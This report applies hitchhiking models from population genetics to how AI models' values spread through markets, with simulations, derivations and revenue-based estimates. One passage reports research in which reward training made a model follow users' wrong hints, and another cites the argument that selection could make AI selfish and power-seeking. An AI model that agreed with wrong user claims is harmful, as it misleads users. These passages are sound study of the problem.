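The hitchhiking variant's success was also temporary. Once nearly everyone has the useful variant, the hitchhiker no longer benefits from being associated with it. Innovation continues to replace the hitchhiker in 1% of its carriers per timestep, and few people switch back to it because few are without it. With four equally good variants, innovation pushes each towards a quarter of the population. A variant that ended its sweep at 80% would fall to 50% in about 60 timesteps from innovation alone, a figure calculated from the paper's settings.

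Drift adds random changes because some people happen to be copied more than others. More links speed up drift, since each act of copying transfers more traits, but they also bring the neutral variant to a higher peak. Yeh and colleagues found that, as a result, the frequency of links made little difference to how long the majority lasted.

This decline has no counterpart in the basic two-locus model, where recombination stops affecting the neutral allele's overall frequency once B has taken over. Cultural innovation can continue after the old technology is gone, so the retained share can peak at the end of a sweep. Predicting the share after that requires a separate rate of change.

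Yeh and colleagues also gave the second trait a payoff, and set the payoff of the innovator's variant up to 10% or 20% below the best. That variant could still hitchhike to a majority, but it did so less often and lost the majority much sooner. After the sweep, the second trait accounted for most of the remaining differences in payoff, so people began to select against the worse variant. Links sped up its replacement by helping better variants spread.

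Hitchhiking is hard to recognise from a trait's frequency alone. Yeh and colleagues compared the diversity of the neutral trait at the end of the sweep with the diversity of an unlinked trait. The two distributions overlapped by 83% when the unlinked trait was in a population with a weak tendency to conform, and by 58% when it spread because of its own payoff. A variant's popularity is therefore weak evidence that people prefer it.

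### Learning again after marriage

*Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking* (Carrignon, Crema and colleagues, 2024) also models the spread of farming, but lets neutral traits move between communities through marriage. Each run begins with ten communities of 70 people on a grid of 100 sites. Eight are incumbents that don't farm, and two are migrants that farm and have different variants of the neutral traits. Farming is a trait of the whole community and raises its birth rate. When the benefit is largest, farming communities grow at about 1.5% per timestep and the others at 0.8%. A community that reaches 100 people splits in two, and the run ends when the grid is full.

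In the model, people marry only outside their own community, so at least one partner has to move. Children learn the neutral traits from a parent. A partner who moves may relearn them, either from people of about the same age or from those at least 20 years older. Carrignon and colleagues ran each combination of settings 125 times and measured the proportion of people in farming communities who had the migrants' original neutral variants.

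The route of learning matters most when wives move to their husbands' communities, people learn the trait only from women, and communities without farming can't adopt farming. If wives never relearn the trait, hitchhiking disappears, because women from the eight incumbent communities marry into the two farming ones early on and teach their own variant to their daughters. The farmers' higher birth rate then spreads that variant too. By the end, the migrant farmers' variant is equally uncommon in both types of community.

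If every wife learns again from older women, the result is nearly the opposite, and almost everyone in the farming communities keeps the migrants' variant despite constant marriage with outsiders. The older women have lived in the community for years and generally have its local variant, so newcomers adopt it and later pass it on. If wives learn from their peers instead, they often copy other women who have recently moved, so both variants persist within communities and hitchhiking is weaker.

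Under the same rule, a trait that people learn only from men stays perfectly associated with farming, because men never move. So two neutral traits can have quite different outcomes even when they spread with the same technology and through the same marriages.

These differences shrink in the version where other communities can adopt farming. In each timestep, a community's chance of adopting a component of farming equals the share of its members who came from communities with that component. Most communities adopt at least part of farming, even when it gives them no benefit. Most of these adopters descend from the incumbents and have their neutral traits, so hitchhiking is weak by every route. A higher birth rate for farmers partly restores hitchhiking.

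Carrignon and colleagues conclude that strong hitchhiking needs at least one of three conditions: a technology that others seldom adopt, a large growth advantage, or frequent relearning after marriage. They think the first two probably held in Neolithic Europe. There is less evidence for the third, though people with recent hunter-gatherer ancestry in early farming cemeteries were usually buried as farmers were. The simulation stops when the land is full, so it covers only the expansion. It also makes communities as likely to abandon farming as to adopt it under equal exposure. Carrignon and colleagues expect that a preference for the better technology would have strengthened hitchhiking.

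### Requirements outside genetics

All of these models require that whoever acquires the useful trait also acquires the neutral one, as happens when farmers raise children or a learner copies a whole package. If people can copy the useful trait alone, it spreads without the neutral one. Two traits found together were not necessarily copied together, because they may work better in combination or have spread within the same isolated group. Yeh and colleagues note that few empirical studies have looked for links between cultural traits. Joint copying may be easier to establish for AI models, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets its abilities and values together.

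The association also has to last for most of the sweep. Cultural carriers can change a trait during their lives, so an association may weaken without any new copying, and it may also recover. For example, a wife who relearns from older women restores a combination that her move had broken. Counting only the events that separate two traits would therefore underestimate hitchhiking.

The hitchhiking model can be used to make predictions only if the rate of separation is measurable. *Assessing the importance of cultural diffusion in the Bantu spread* uses a suitable quantity, C, the number of non-farmers who take up farming per pioneering farmer per generation. Conversion makes farming spread faster by adding new farmers at the front, so the paper estimates its role by comparing the observed speed of the spread with the speed that a model predicts.

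Speed alone gives a poor estimate of hitchhiking, however. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* reviews earlier work in which conversion accounts for between none and about 40% of the speed in Europe, with one analysis allowing at most 21%. In Cohen and Ackland's equations, the front initially moves at 2√(D/τ + Dγ), so a contribution of 21% implies that γ is roughly half the farmers' growth rate. If farmers started at 1% of their maximum density and hunter-gatherers remained available throughout, the retained share would be only about a tenth, compared with 1 if there were no conversion. Fairly similar speeds are therefore compatible with both almost complete hitchhiking and very little. These numbers are approximate because the calculation uses a simpler model than the studies under review.

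Ancestry is a more direct measure. If farming spread only through migration and farmers married only each other, the hunter-gatherers' genes would disappear, whereas hunter-gatherers who took up farming would leave some of their ancestry in later populations. Penn State's *Ancient DNA reveals farming spread through migration, locals slow to adopt it* reports that the university's researchers concluded that migration was the dominant factor and adoption by hunter-gatherers played a minimal role.

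## What in an AI market corresponds to each term?

In the spread of farming, conversion corresponded to recombination. Applying the 1974 model to an AI market requires a counterpart for every term. In the table below, the market is all the work people give to AI models in a month, and a model's share is its fraction of that work.

| Term in the 1974 model | Counterpart in an AI market | How well it fits |
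|---|---|---|
| Individual | A unit of use, such as one request | Fairly well. Organisms reproduce, whereas people decide whether the next request goes to the same model. |
| Favoured allele | Superior capability | Partly. Capability comes in degrees, and several developers can reach the same level independently. |
| Neutral allele | A value trait | Well, as long as buyers ignore the trait when they choose a model. |
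| Selection coefficient, s | The monthly growth advantage that capability gives a model | Fairly well. The advantage shrinks when rivals improve, and price and marketing also affect growth. |
| Recombination rate, r | The retraining rate, v | Partly. Recombination needs a partner with the other allele, and retraining does not. |
| Starting share, p0 | The model's market share when its spread begins | Well, but it need not be tiny. |
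| Generation | A calendar month | Well. Both s and v are monthly rates, so their ratio would be the same in weeks or years. |
| Population size, N | The number of people and organisations that choose a model independently | Partly. Some of them control far more use than others. |

An individual in the hitchhiking model corresponds to a request rather than a person, because one programmer may use three AI models in a day. Heterozygosity is then the probability that two randomly drawn requests go to AI models with different values.

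The number of requests is a poor guide to the role of chance, however, because a bank that switches its customer service to another model moves millions of requests with one decision. Random drift in market shares depends on the number of deciders, with large ones counting for more. A common measure of the effective number of deciders is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of use. If one buyer accounts for a fifth of all use, the effective number can't exceed 25, however many small buyers share the rest.

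In the genetic model, population size also sets the starting share, p0. *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (2026) describes the standard case, in which a mutation begins in one individual out of N. In an AI market, a developer with existing customers can move many of them to a new model on release day, so p0 has to be measured separately. At an illustrative s of 0.1 per month, a model takes about 46 months to become common from a starting share of 1%, and about 138 months from a share of one in a million.

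### Capability with several origins

The favoured allele is probably the weakest match in the table. Maynard Smith and Haigh assumed that B arises once, but rival developers can reach a capability without copying the model that had it first, and the models they build then spread too, with their own values.

*The Effects of Microsatellite Selection on Linked Sequence Diversity* examines the equivalent case in genetics, in which the favoured mutation keeps recurring. Microsatellites are short repeated stretches of DNA that mutate often. Many copies of the best version are recent mutations of worse ones and don't descend from the first copy, so selection often fails to bring any single set of neighbouring alleles to high frequency.

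Stephan (2021), in *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*, adds recurrent mutation to the 1974 equations. Let μ be the fraction of b chromosomes that mutate to B per generation. Without recombination, Stephan's solution implies that the retained share at the end of the sweep is

h = p0(s + μ)/(sp0 + μ).

This form of the result, which does not appear in the paper, comes from setting the final frequency of B to 1. In a market, μ is the fraction of rivals' use that gains the capability independently each month. With p0 = 1% and s = 0.1, raising μ from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers h from 0.50 to 0.10.

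Such small rates matter because the rivals together are much larger at the start. When the leader has 1% of the market, 1% of its rivals' use is nearly as much as all of its own. Stronger selection reduces the effect by giving rivals less time to catch up, and Stephan cites simulations in which multiple origins became rarer as s increased. A rival usually catches up by releasing a new model, so the change would happen in jumps, and the constant rate μ is only an average.

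### A cheap change can be a rare one

The recombination rate, r, corresponds to how often people retrain a value, so a value that is easy to retrain doesn't necessarily have a high r. Fine-tuning a model can take little money or time. In one experiment in Gilestro (2026), *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, small language models learned each new skill from 300 new examples and 150 old ones. But if nobody retrains a value, its r is zero, even if anyone could change it in an afternoon.

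The rate depends on who can change the value, who wants to, and who does. Let c be the share of the model's use controlled by someone who can change the value, w the share of that use whose controllers want to change it, and d the chance per month that they act if they can and want to. Then

v = c × w × d.

If c is 40%, w is 5% and d is 10%, the retraining rate v is 0.002 per month. Cheaper tools could raise c and d, but v could not exceed w even if both were 100%. People are also unlikely to want to change a value they haven't noticed.

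Who can change a value depends largely on whether the model's weights are open. If a customer overrides a value with a system prompt, the value counts as replaced only while the prompt is in place.

This breakdown also shows why the rate may not be constant. Every chromosome has the same chance of recombining in each generation, but people who are content with a model's values may never change them. In the example, people who are both able and willing to change the value account for only 2% of use. If that group never grows, at least 98% of the model's use keeps the original value indefinitely, whereas a constant rate of 0.002 would predict 79% after ten years. A constant v is reasonable only if new people keep acquiring the means and the motive to change the value, so measurements of how often values change should cover more than the first few months after release.

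### Retraining after the rivals are gone

Recombination has less effect as b chromosomes become rarer, but a company can retrain a model to change its answers about abortion even if no other model exists. The following derivation, which is original to this report, corrects for this difference.

Let F be the share of the winning model's use that still has the value the model had at release. Suppose that a fraction v of this use has the value replaced each month and that none of it changes back. Suppose also that new use divides among the original and retrained versions in proportion to their current use, just as offspring inherit whichever version their parents carry. Growth then leaves F unchanged, and only retraining reduces it:

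dF/dt = −vF, so F = exp(−vt).

Capability makes the model's odds of use, o = p/(1 − p), grow at rate s. The odds rise from o0 to o1 in ln(o1/o0)/s months. Substituting this for t gives

F = (o0/o1)^(v/s).

With recombination, the loss has the additional factor (1 − p). If no rival has the founder's value, dF/dt = −r(1 − p)F, so F = (p0/p1)^(r/s), where p1 is the market share reached. Since p1 can't exceed 1, F never falls below p0^(r/s), the approximation for a completed sweep. With retraining, F depends on the odds, which have no upper limit, so retraining can eventually remove the founder's value altogether.

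The derivation's least certain assumption is that new customers choose between versions in proportion to how much each is used. Many will instead get the original from the developer, regardless of how earlier customers changed their copies. If all new customers do this, the amount of use with the original value, K = pF, obeys dK/dt = dp/dt − vK, and their arrival keeps F higher than it would be under proportional choice.

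The table compares the three cases for a starting share of 1%, with s = 0.1 per month and a monthly rate of 0.01 for either recombination or retraining. These values are illustrative.

| Market share reached | Months | F, recombination | F, retraining, new use in proportion | F, retraining, new users get the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 68 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
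| 99% | 92 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 99.9% | 115 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Recombination has nearly all its effect before the model reaches half the market. Retraining continues at the same pace, and once few new users are left to win, F halves about every 69 months in both retraining columns. Which column is more realistic depends on how the model spreads. Popular derivatives of an open-weight model can attract their own users, as the proportional version assumes. But customers who fine-tune a closed model for their own products have little effect on what the next customer receives.

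A change by the developer is different because it can reach every user at once. If there is a 1% chance each month that the developer changes the value everywhere, the formula gives the average over many possible histories. After 46 months, there is a 63% chance that the original value remains in all use of the model and a 37% chance that it remains in none.

Published models of hitchhiking with continuing mutation have the same mathematics. In Stephan's equation for chromosomes that carry the favoured allele, the recombination term contains (1 − x), where x is that allele's frequency, but the terms for mutation at the neighbouring locus do not. Retraining is closer to mutation than to recombination in this respect.

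*Estimating the Strength of Selective Sweeps from Deep Population Diversity Data* (Messer and Neher, 2012) calculates how neutral mutations change the founder's stretch of DNA during a sweep. The share that remains unchanged approaches exp(−ut), where u is the mutation rate per generation. Replacing u with v gives the retraining result. The paper also finds that common versions continue to become less common after the sweep, as further mutations turn them into new, rare ones.

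Their model also predicts how common the altered versions become. Each mutation creates a new version with the same advantage as the original, so a version that arises early has longer to multiply. The founder's version typically ends up s/u times as common as the next most common version and 2s/u times as common as the one after that. If v is a tenth of s, the most used retrained version of an AI model would have about a tenth of the original's use. This holds only if retrained versions are as attractive as the original and new users choose among versions in proportion to their current use. Messer and Neher estimate the strength of selection in HIV from the frequencies of altered versions. Usage figures for a model's retrained versions could be used to try to estimate v/s in the same way.

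*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) also treats retraining as mutation. It simulates a population of AI models that hold sets of beliefs. Each belief has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value to the world, and only the test score affects how often a model is copied. Some versions include mutation, which swaps individual beliefs at random. Eicher likens this to fine-tuning, mixing training data or training on human feedback.

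In the simplest version, copies are exact. When test score and true value were uncorrelated, the average true value after selection was −0.028, close to zero, but it varied by 0.120 around this across 50 runs. A neutral hitchhiking trait should behave this way, moving in a definite direction in any single sweep but in no preferred direction on average. Eicher also found that changing the strength of selection affected the speed of the process but had little effect on the final true value. The ratio r/s suggests why, since it is zero however strong selection is if nothing separates beliefs from the models that hold them.

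### Merging as recombination

Gilestro instead makes model merging the counterpart of recombination. Merging combines two or more trained models into a new one, usually by averaging their weights. It is a common practice, and thousands of merged models are publicly available. Gilestro gives a dictionary for populations of models that inherit from one another over several generations. Some of its entries:

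| Population genetics | Populations of AI models | Evidence Gilestro gives |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic drift | Training on a limited sample of another model's output | Exact theory and trained networks |
| Immigration | Adding verified real data in each generation | Exact theory, with the direction confirmed in trained networks |
| Recombination | Merging models | Trained language models |
| Reproductive isolation | Merges that fail because the parents learned conflicting conventions | Trained networks, but only with conflict introduced deliberately |
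| Mating system | Which models merge with which | Simulation only |

Retraining on a single parent's output corresponds to asexual reproduction. If useful skills arise in two separate lines, neither line can inherit the other's skill, but merging the lines can combine the two skills.

Gilestro tested this with specialists, which were copies of one base model that had each learned a single type of puzzle or arithmetic. Merges of three specialists beat the best of the three, scoring 0.65 against 0.59 for models with half a billion weights and 0.87 against 0.81 for models with seven billion. On harder tasks, averaging and the best specialist both scored 0.41, while sending each question to the right specialist scored 0.50. Gilestro compares averaging to blending inheritance, the pre-Mendelian idea that offspring are an average of their parents, because averaging dilutes a skill that only one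 parent has.

The experiments on failed merges are more relevant to values. Gilestro trained pairs of language models to sort lists in opposite directions when a question didn't specify the order. At full conflict, the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 on these questions in three runs, while the parents scored 0.23 to 0.25. By contrast, when the parents trained on unrelated tasks, the merged models' scores rose from 0.76 to 0.95 as the parents' training increased twelvefold. In image classifiers, raising the proportion of categories with conflicting labels reduced the merged model's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.03.

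Across 39 pairs of models, merging tended to do more damage when the parents more often gave different answers to the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.45, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Distance between the parents' weights did not predict which merges would fail. Disagreement between the parents' answers was a better predictor, but the sample was too small to show that it was significantly better than the other measures.

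Repeated merging also reduced accuracy. In a population of three lines, each line learned a new skill in each of six generations. Accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27 in lines that had to merge with another every generation, while lines that never merged reached 0.80. The collapse came at the same time whether the conflicting skills were introduced earlier or later, so conflict alone can't explain it. Lines that were allowed to skip harmful merges avoided the collapse and ended as accurate as those that never merged.

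Gilestro concludes from the failed merges that the unit of inheritance is a convention, a way of answering a class of questions. Two conventions for the same question are like alternative alleles at one locus, since a model can follow only one of them. A value trait could be such a convention, for example if one model criticises a certain government on request and another declines. Gilestro's experiments tested sorting, labels and answer formats, but not moral or political answers. If those behave the same way, merging is likely to damage the answers on which the parent models disagree, whereas genetic recombination passes on one allele or the other intact.

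The two counterparts of recombination therefore cover different practices. Merging describes the production of a new model from existing ones, with rival models as a source of other values. The retraining rate describes changes to a model in use, through fine-tuning, developer updates or lasting system prompts. Both can happen during the same sweep. If m is the monthly rate at which merging with rivals replaces the founder's value when rivals have the whole market, and partners are chosen in proportion to use, the derivation above extends to

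F = (o0/o1)^(v/s) × (p0/p1)^(m/s).

With m and v both at 0.01 and the other values as before, F is 0.25 when the model reaches 99% of the market, compared with 0.40 from retraining alone.

Merging may not fade out as completely as the second factor implies. A chromosome disappears when its last carrier dies, but the weights of an open model can stay on a public server after everyone has stopped using it. Gilestro compares stored models to a seed bank, which lets a plant population breed with its own past. In the six-generation experiment, lines that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier scored 0.66, far better than the 0.27 for lines that merged with a contemporary. Stored rivals could likewise supply other values after the winner has taken the whole market, if someone wants them.

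### The objection from domestication

Engineers design AI models and companies choose which to release, so one may doubt whether natural selection applies to them. Boudry and Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine*, replying to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition subjects AI systems to natural selection, which will tend to make them selfish and power-seeking. He relied on Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and offspring inherit the relevant differences.

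Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet these conditions but consider them a bare minimum. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, depending on how blind the process is and how traits pass between individuals. AI developers partly understand what they are changing and can make large changes at once, or even design new systems from scratch. They also borrow from competitors, which mixes the lines of descent.

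Boudry and Friederich think the better comparison is domestication, which is usually defined by human control over reproduction. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Competition between AI companies could similarly favour safe products if customers and regulators demand them, as happened in aviation. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

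The objection is strong against a prediction about which traits selection will favour. Hitchhiking, however, concerns the traits that spread along with the favoured ones, and it does not matter who or what does the selecting. The coefficient s measures how much faster one variant spreads than another, whether the cause is a predator or a purchasing manager. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from or why some variants reproduce more.

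Breeders also change traits they did not intend to change, as Darwin observed. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) quote him in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and look for the same effect in reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which the developer rewards good answers. Reinforcement learning is selection with a deliberately chosen target. The population is a single model's possible answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

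Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a hint from the user, such as a remark that someone else had suggested D. They rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. When tested with wrong hints, models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost all of them. Agreeing with the user spread because it had coincided with being correct often enough, although the developers never rewarded agreement itself.

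Soubki and colleagues predicted this change closely with the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to calculate how the average level of any trait changes:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, trait) + average change in the trait during transmission.

Here ω is the factor by which each variant's frequency grows, and the second average is weighted by ω. The covariance, Cov, is positive if variants with more of the trait grow faster. The derivation uses the size of ω but assumes nothing about its cause, so the equation applies to foresighted selection as well as blind selection.

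The equation can also be applied to an AI market, although Soubki and colleagues do not do this. The first term is the change in average values that occurs because some models gain users faster than others, and the second includes the effect of retraining. When one model has the whole market, there are no differences in growth between models, so the first term is zero and any further change in values must come from retraining.

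Developers' foresight affects some of the assumptions behind the two-locus result. Genetic sweeps favour neither neutral allele on average because the beneficial mutation arises in a random founder, but AI developers choose many of their models' values. If most leading developers prefer the same value, repeated sweeps will favour it, even if buyers are indifferent. The formula for h still applies to each sweep because it takes the founder's value as given.

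The retraining rate may also change as a model spreads. Boudry (2025), in his plain-language version of *The Selfish Machine*, points out that companies rush to update chatbots that encourage suicide or tell journalists to leave their spouses. A harmful trait that attracts publicity can therefore have a very high retraining rate, while one that nobody notices has a rate near zero. If v varies over time, exp(−vt) becomes exp(−V), where V is the sum of the monthly rates since release. The rest of the derivation stays the same.

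Domestication protects least when the selector can't see which other traits are changing. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that developers often don't understand the inner workings of their models, and compare these developers to early breeders, who knew nothing of the molecular basis of heredity. Some of those breeders' potato varieties turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Boudry and Friederich argue that this ignorance does not by itself favour selfishness. But it leaves room for neutral traits to hitchhike.

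Borrowing between companies and designing from scratch are harder to fit into the equations. A rival that copies a technique but not the weights gains the capability without the leader's values. This adds to μ and can sharply reduce hitchhiking. A developer that designs a replacement for its own model from scratch may keep the old values or choose others. If it chooses others, the new model is the founder of a separate sweep, even if its users never change supplier.

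## How large is a leading model's selection coefficient?

Two readings of a model's market share are enough to estimate s. The odds of use, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially at rate s, so their logarithm rises by s every month:

s = [ln(o1) − ln(o0)]/t.

Here o0 and o1 are the odds at the first and second readings, and t is the number of months between them.

Suppose a model goes from 5% to 50% of all use in 12 months. Its odds rise from 0.053 to 1 and the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 2.94, so s is about 0.25 a month. If s stayed the same for another 12 months, the model would reach 95%. The estimate uses odds instead of shares because, even with s constant, the model's share would grow tenfold in the first year and less than twofold in the second.

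A third reading can test whether s is constant. In this example, a constant s would put the model at 19% after six months. If it had instead reached 40%, s would have been 0.42 in the first half of the year and 0.07 in the second.

The odds also equal the model's use divided by its rivals' combined use. This makes s the model's growth rate minus that of its rivals combined, whatever the size of the market, so a rival can lose share while keeping all its customers.

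### An estimate from revenue

Comparable usage figures for every AI model are not public, but revenue figures are available for two leading developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), because the companies disclose them or investors leak them. The figures are usually run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to a company statement in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's run rate was over $20 billion in 2025, according to OpenAI's finance chief, cited by Sherwood News, and over $40 billion by mid-August 2026, according to The Business Times.

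If these two companies were the whole market, Anthropic's odds would have risen from 9/20 (0.45) to 65/40 (1.63). The logarithm of the odds would have risen by 1.28 over about seven months, so s is about 0.18 a month. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue doubled from 31% to 62%.

The run rates are unaudited, and some come from unnamed sources. A 10% error in any one of the four figures would change s by about 0.014.

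A much larger discrepancy appeared in late September, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Anthropic's run rate was then probably about $75 billion, if it grew steadily from $65 billion to $81 billion on 31 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports the October figure from a regulatory filing by the company. On these figures, s since the end of 2025 falls to 0.10, or to 0.08 if Anthropic did not grow after July.

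Later reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue well below $70 billion. OpenAI told investors in September that it was about $50 billion, according to a Russian-language article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, an average of $40 billion a year, which fits $50 billion at the end of September better than $70 billion. Different definitions of recurring revenue may explain part of the gap.

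The table gives s for several periods. No source publishes these values, which are calculated from the reported revenue.

| Period | Anthropic : OpenAI at start ($ billion) | At end | Months | s per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to late July or mid-August 2026 | 9 : 20 | 65 : 40 | 7 | 0.18 |
| End of 2025 to end of September, with $70 billion for OpenAI | 9 : 20 | 75 : 70 | 9 | 0.10 |
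| End of 2025 to end of October | 9 : 20 | 81 : 50 | 10 | 0.13 |
| Late July or mid-August to end of October | 65 : 40 | 81 : 50 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Second quarter to third quarter, revenue in the quarter | 11.5 : 6.7 | 17 : 10 | 3 | 0.00 |

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI hardly changed after the spring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters and OpenAI's by nearly 50%, whereas Anthropic's had grown by more than 140% in the quarter before. The average s of 0.18 a month combines a value of about 0.3 between the end of 2025 and the middle of the second quarter with a value close to zero since then.

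Anthropic warns in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). If OpenAI keeps growing in the meantime, s could become negative.

Annual and quarterly revenue provide a check that doesn't depend on run rates. OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar Anthropic earned in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar OpenAI earned. The midpoints of the two periods are 13.5 months apart, which gives an s of about 0.12 per month.

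Anthropic counts all sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. This exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but if it does so by a constant factor, s is unaffected, because the factor cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from the other. If cloud sales became a larger part of Anthropic's business, the exaggeration would grow and raise s.

Revenue also excludes unpaid use. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. More than a billion people therefore use it each week without a subscription. Most of Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text its models process, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Anthropic's share of use is therefore probably well below its 62% share of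 revenue. Again, this omission affects s only if the ratio of unpaid to paid use changes.

A two-company market also leaves out Google, xAI, Meta and the developers of open-weight models. If their combined revenue grew faster than OpenAI's, then Anthropic's s against the whole market is lower than the value in the table.

### Token shares on a marketplace

Some direct data on use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of AI models. It publishes the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that each model processes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) combined these data in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* with Microsoft Azure cloud records of how much individual companies used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. They warn that OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young technology companies and programmers, so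 its market shares do not represent the world market.

The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 processed about 60% of all tokens that month. The same ten had about 30% in September and none in February, when none of them existed yet. The rise from September to December gives an s of 0.42 a month for the group. This overestimates s for a typical new model, because the ten were chosen after they had succeeded.

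Shares on OpenRouter also reverse quickly. Open-weight models rose from about 25% of tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, an s of 0.13, then fell back to 25% by December, an s of −0.22. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model. Anthropic peaked at half of all tokens early in the year, Google reached just over 40% by midyear, and xAI took substantial share from both after August.

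A constant s doesn't fit how new models spread. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier analysis of OpenRouter data, tracked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their release. Use of each model jumped at first and levelled off within a few weeks, though it could keep growing more slowly afterwards.

With growth like this, the estimate of s depends heavily on the date of the second reading. If a model goes from 1% to 20% in three weeks and stays there, s is 4.6 a month measured over those three weeks, 0.53 a month over six months and 0.27 a month over a year. It is better to count the initial jump as part of the starting share, p0, because it is mostly existing customers trying or switching to the new model.

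The switching is often between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were hardly affected. But Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without visible loss to other models. Demirer and colleagues compared use in the 20 days before and after each release, so a large customer joining OpenRouter in the same weeks could have distorted the results.

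Most companies mainly use one model. In the Azure data, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these companies still used a single model for over 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were experimenting with alternatives rather than regularly using different models for different tasks.

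### How much of the growth comes from capability?

The geneticists' selection coefficient, s, corresponds only to the growth that a model's capability causes. People also choose a model for its price or because their employer already has a contract, and this spreads its values too. Total growth therefore determines how fast the values spread, but we can't tell from it how far they would have spread through capability alone.

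Price is the easiest of these influences to measure. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, finds that models priced 10% lower get only about 0.5–0.7% more use. But better models usually cost more, so this comparison mixes the effects of price and quality.

Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that offer the same open-weight model at different prices, so capability is practically identical. Using 32,539 daily observations, they estimated that a 10% price cut increases a provider's use by about 11%. Part of that response may come from OpenRouter's software, which can choose providers automatically based partly on price. The estimate also covers only switching between sellers of one model, and switching to a different model may require more work.

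If use responds to price roughly one for one, a price cut leaves revenue almost unchanged, since the extra use makes up for the lower price. Revenue would then exclude most of the effect of price on growth, while token counts would include it. OpenAI cut prices aggressively in 2026. If its average price per token halved relative to Anthropic's during the ten months to October, Anthropic's s would be 0.13 measured by revenue but 0.06 measured by use. The halving is hypothetical because neither company's average price is public.

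Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores but still account for a minority of tokens, so low prices alone are not enough to win the market. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may miss some differences in ability, or that buyers may distrust open models because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or limited customer support.

Higher capability does not always attract more use. In December 2025, the best available model scored just over 0.7 on a composite of benchmarks, but 90% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A large improvement in programming ability may therefore give a model a high s among programmers and almost none among translators.

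Habit can keep people using a model after a better one appears. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25. Gemini also scored higher on a programming benchmark, 72.9% against 60.4% for Claude without its extended reasoning mode, yet Claude remained more popular. Fradkin could not tell whether users saw a quality the benchmark didn't measure or stayed because of branding and better integration with their programming tools.

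Distribution limits which models customers can choose. During the period Demirer and colleagues studied, OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure, so Azure customers could not easily choose Claude, however capable it was. By April 2026, Claude was available on the three largest cloud platforms, and Anthropic said no other leading model was on all three. Some of Claude's growth in 2026 may come from this wider availability.

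A shortage of computing capacity has the opposite effect, because a developer that can't serve all its customers grows more slowly than demand for its models. Anthropic said it needed its April agreement with Google and Broadcom, for several gigawatts of specialised chips, to keep pace with its growth. By November, it had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. If capacity held Anthropic back, its measured s understates its advantage with customers.

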